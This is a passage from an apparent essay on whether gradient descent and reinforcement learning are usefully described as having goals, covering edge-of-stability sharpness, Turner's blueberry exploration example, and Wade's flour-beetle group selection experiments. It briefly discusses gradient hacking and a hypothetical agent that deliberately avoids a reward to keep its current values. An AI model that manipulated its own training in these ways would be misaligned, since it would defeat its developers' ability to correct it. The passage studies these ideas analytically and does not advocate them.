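This function is flat where gradient descent stays at one point and where it bounces forever between two, such as 3.70 and 4.20 in the two-valley example. In the related model, the midpoint of the bounce moves downhill on this function while the width of the bounce moves uphill. So even a close mathematical description of gradient descent doesn't have to be a single quantity that goes down.

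Language models often train near this edge too. At points during pretraining, Cai and colleagues replaced the true loss with an approximation that has constant curvature, and corrected for the downward-curving directions. In one example, simulated training on the approximation stayed stable at the real step size but diverged when the steps were 20% longer. The pattern was common, but it disappeared when the step size became small enough, as it does late in many runs, or when batches were too small.

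### Whether to call these preferences

Gradient descent can be described as having opposite desires. Someone who reads about flatter solutions might conclude that it prefers flatness, but Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that at the edge of stability it is constantly "trying" (their quotation marks) to increase the sharpness.

Cohen and colleagues had a good reason to describe gradient descent as "trying to sharpen". They trained a network until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the step size, which raised the limit on sharpness to 300. The sharpness began to climb at once, though nothing else had changed. This would have surprised anyone who thought gradient descent favoured flat solutions. But the description fails in other cases. The 2021 experiments found less sharpening in wider networks and on easier tasks, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness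 rises only under certain conditions on the initial sharpness and the effective step size.

Calling these tendencies preferences is useful because it reminds people that two solutions with equally low loss aren't necessarily equally likely. For a fixed step size, "it prefers solutions no sharper than this" is a fair summary. But an agent's preferences normally stay the same when its tools change, whereas this one depends on the step size an engineer chose. "The steps can't settle where the loss curves more sharply than 2 divided by the step size" is hardly longer, and it also lets readers predict what happens when the engineer changes the step size.

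### Experience the policy never collects

Reinforcement learning updates a policy only on what the policy itself has tried, so it can miss a larger reward, as an example in Turner's 2022 exchange with Christiano shows. An agent has learned to seek raspberries, which earn a reward of 1. It now faces a maze containing a blueberry that would earn 100. Let p be the probability that its policy takes the path to the blueberry rather than to another raspberry. The expected return is (1 − p) + 100p. If a single number controls p through the S-shaped formula used earlier, the slope of the return with respect to that number is 99 × p(1 − p). The slope is 0.98 when p is 1%, about 0.0001 when p is one in a million, and zero when p is zero, however large the blueberry's reward.

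An agent that wanted high reward would have a reason to explore a part of the maze it had never seen, because it might find more reward there. A policy-gradient update adds no bonus for unseen places, so developers who want exploration have to build it in, for instance by forcing some random moves.

Turner also argued that a clever agent might deliberately keep p at zero, because it could foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. A commenter called this bizarre, since an agent able to predict how a future reward would change it could also predict the reward. The commenter thought any sensible planning agent would take the blueberry, and was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, would do so.

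Another participant defended Turner's agent, noting that planners also rely on learned estimates of how good each situation is, and that these could still favour raspberries. The commenter replied that when EfficientZero's planning finds a better outcome, its updates correct the estimates. Turner said he wasn't claiming that such an agent would be indifferent to reward. He compared its caution to the way people learned to avoid vices, which they recognised as self-reinforcing long before anyone knew about the brain's reward circuits.

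The commenter has the stronger argument about EfficientZero, provided that its model predicts a reward for blueberries, which it may not do if the program has never encountered one. But that argument applies to an agent that contains a planner. Turner's simpler point about the update still holds, because nothing in a plain policy-gradient method would send the policy down the unexplored path. When exploration happens, it comes from chance, from the developers, or from a policy that has learned to explore.

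Some researchers also worry about gradient hacking, in which a network would deliberately influence its own training to protect its goals. But EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* argues that the usual framing of the idea is confused.

### The flour beetles

Biologists once made a serious mistake by asking what a sensible planner would choose. According to Tooby (2023), the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that selection between groups had led animals to reproduce less than they could so that their group wouldn't outgrow its food supply. Someone designing a population of foxes and rabbits might well build in such restraint.

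Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* explains why natural selection rarely favors individuals that sacrifice for their group. When a fox eats fewer rabbits, the ones it spares also feed the cubs of unrestrained foxes. In one simulation he describes, self-sacrifice reduced an individual's fitness by 3%, and entirely self-sacrificing groups were twice as fit as selfish ones. Self-sacrifice persisted alongside selfishness in groups of 25 but disappeared in groups of 50.

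The biologist Michael Wade imposed selection between groups of flour beetles in the laboratory. Every 37 days, he selected some colonies for large adult populations and others for small ones (Wade 1976, *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*). According to Yudkowsky's essay, adults in the colonies selected for small populations began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restraining their breeding.

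Some arithmetic makes the result less surprising. Suppose a colony has ten females that lay ten eggs each. If one lays only six, the colony has 96 eggs, and about 6% are hers. If she lays ten and eats four of the others' eggs, the colony again has 96, but about 10% are hers. An experimenter who counts adults can't tell the two colonies apart, but selection within the colony favours the cannibal.

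People who predict the results of AI training can go wrong by starting from a target, imagining how a well-meaning designer would reach it, and expecting training to do the same. It is safer to list the easy ways to raise the score from the network's current state, including undesirable ones, and ask which of them the updates would reach first.

### When it is enough to predict the endpoint

The beetle experiments can also be used to defend goal talk. In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter objected that the means didn't matter, because the populations did become small. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that selection between groups had been effective in every one. Someone who predicted only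 that selecting for small populations would produce small populations would have been right, even without knowing any beetle biology.

Predictions about loss often succeed in the same way. An engineer can expect the loss to be lower next week without knowing about sharpness. The central flow helps explain why, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along its path, even though it fluctuates at the actual weights. In the two-valley example, the engineer would correctly predict that the loss would fall from 64, but not how far.

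Such predictions are most reliable when they concern the quantity that training measures, on data like the training data, in a run whose settings people have already tuned. The policy must also be able to improve step by step, or at least have a reasonable chance of stumbling on the better behaviour. Predictions are much less reliable when they concern how the policy achieves a result, which of several equally good solutions it learns, how it behaves in new situations, or whether it will learn a strategy that it almost never tries. Many of the predictions that matter for safety are of these less reliable kinds.

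Researchers could measure how much the details of the training procedure help in predicting a network's behavior. They would train, say, 50 copies of a network to the same loss, varying the starting weights, the step size and the order of the data. One forecaster would see only the loss and the training data, and another would also see how each copy had been trained. Both would predict how each copy behaves on inputs unlike any in training. If the first forecaster did as well as the second, describing training in terms of goals would lose no predictive accuracy by ignoring the procedure.

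The GRPO experiments described earlier have begun to show how rare a strategy can be in reinforcement learning before the prediction that "training will find the reward" fails.
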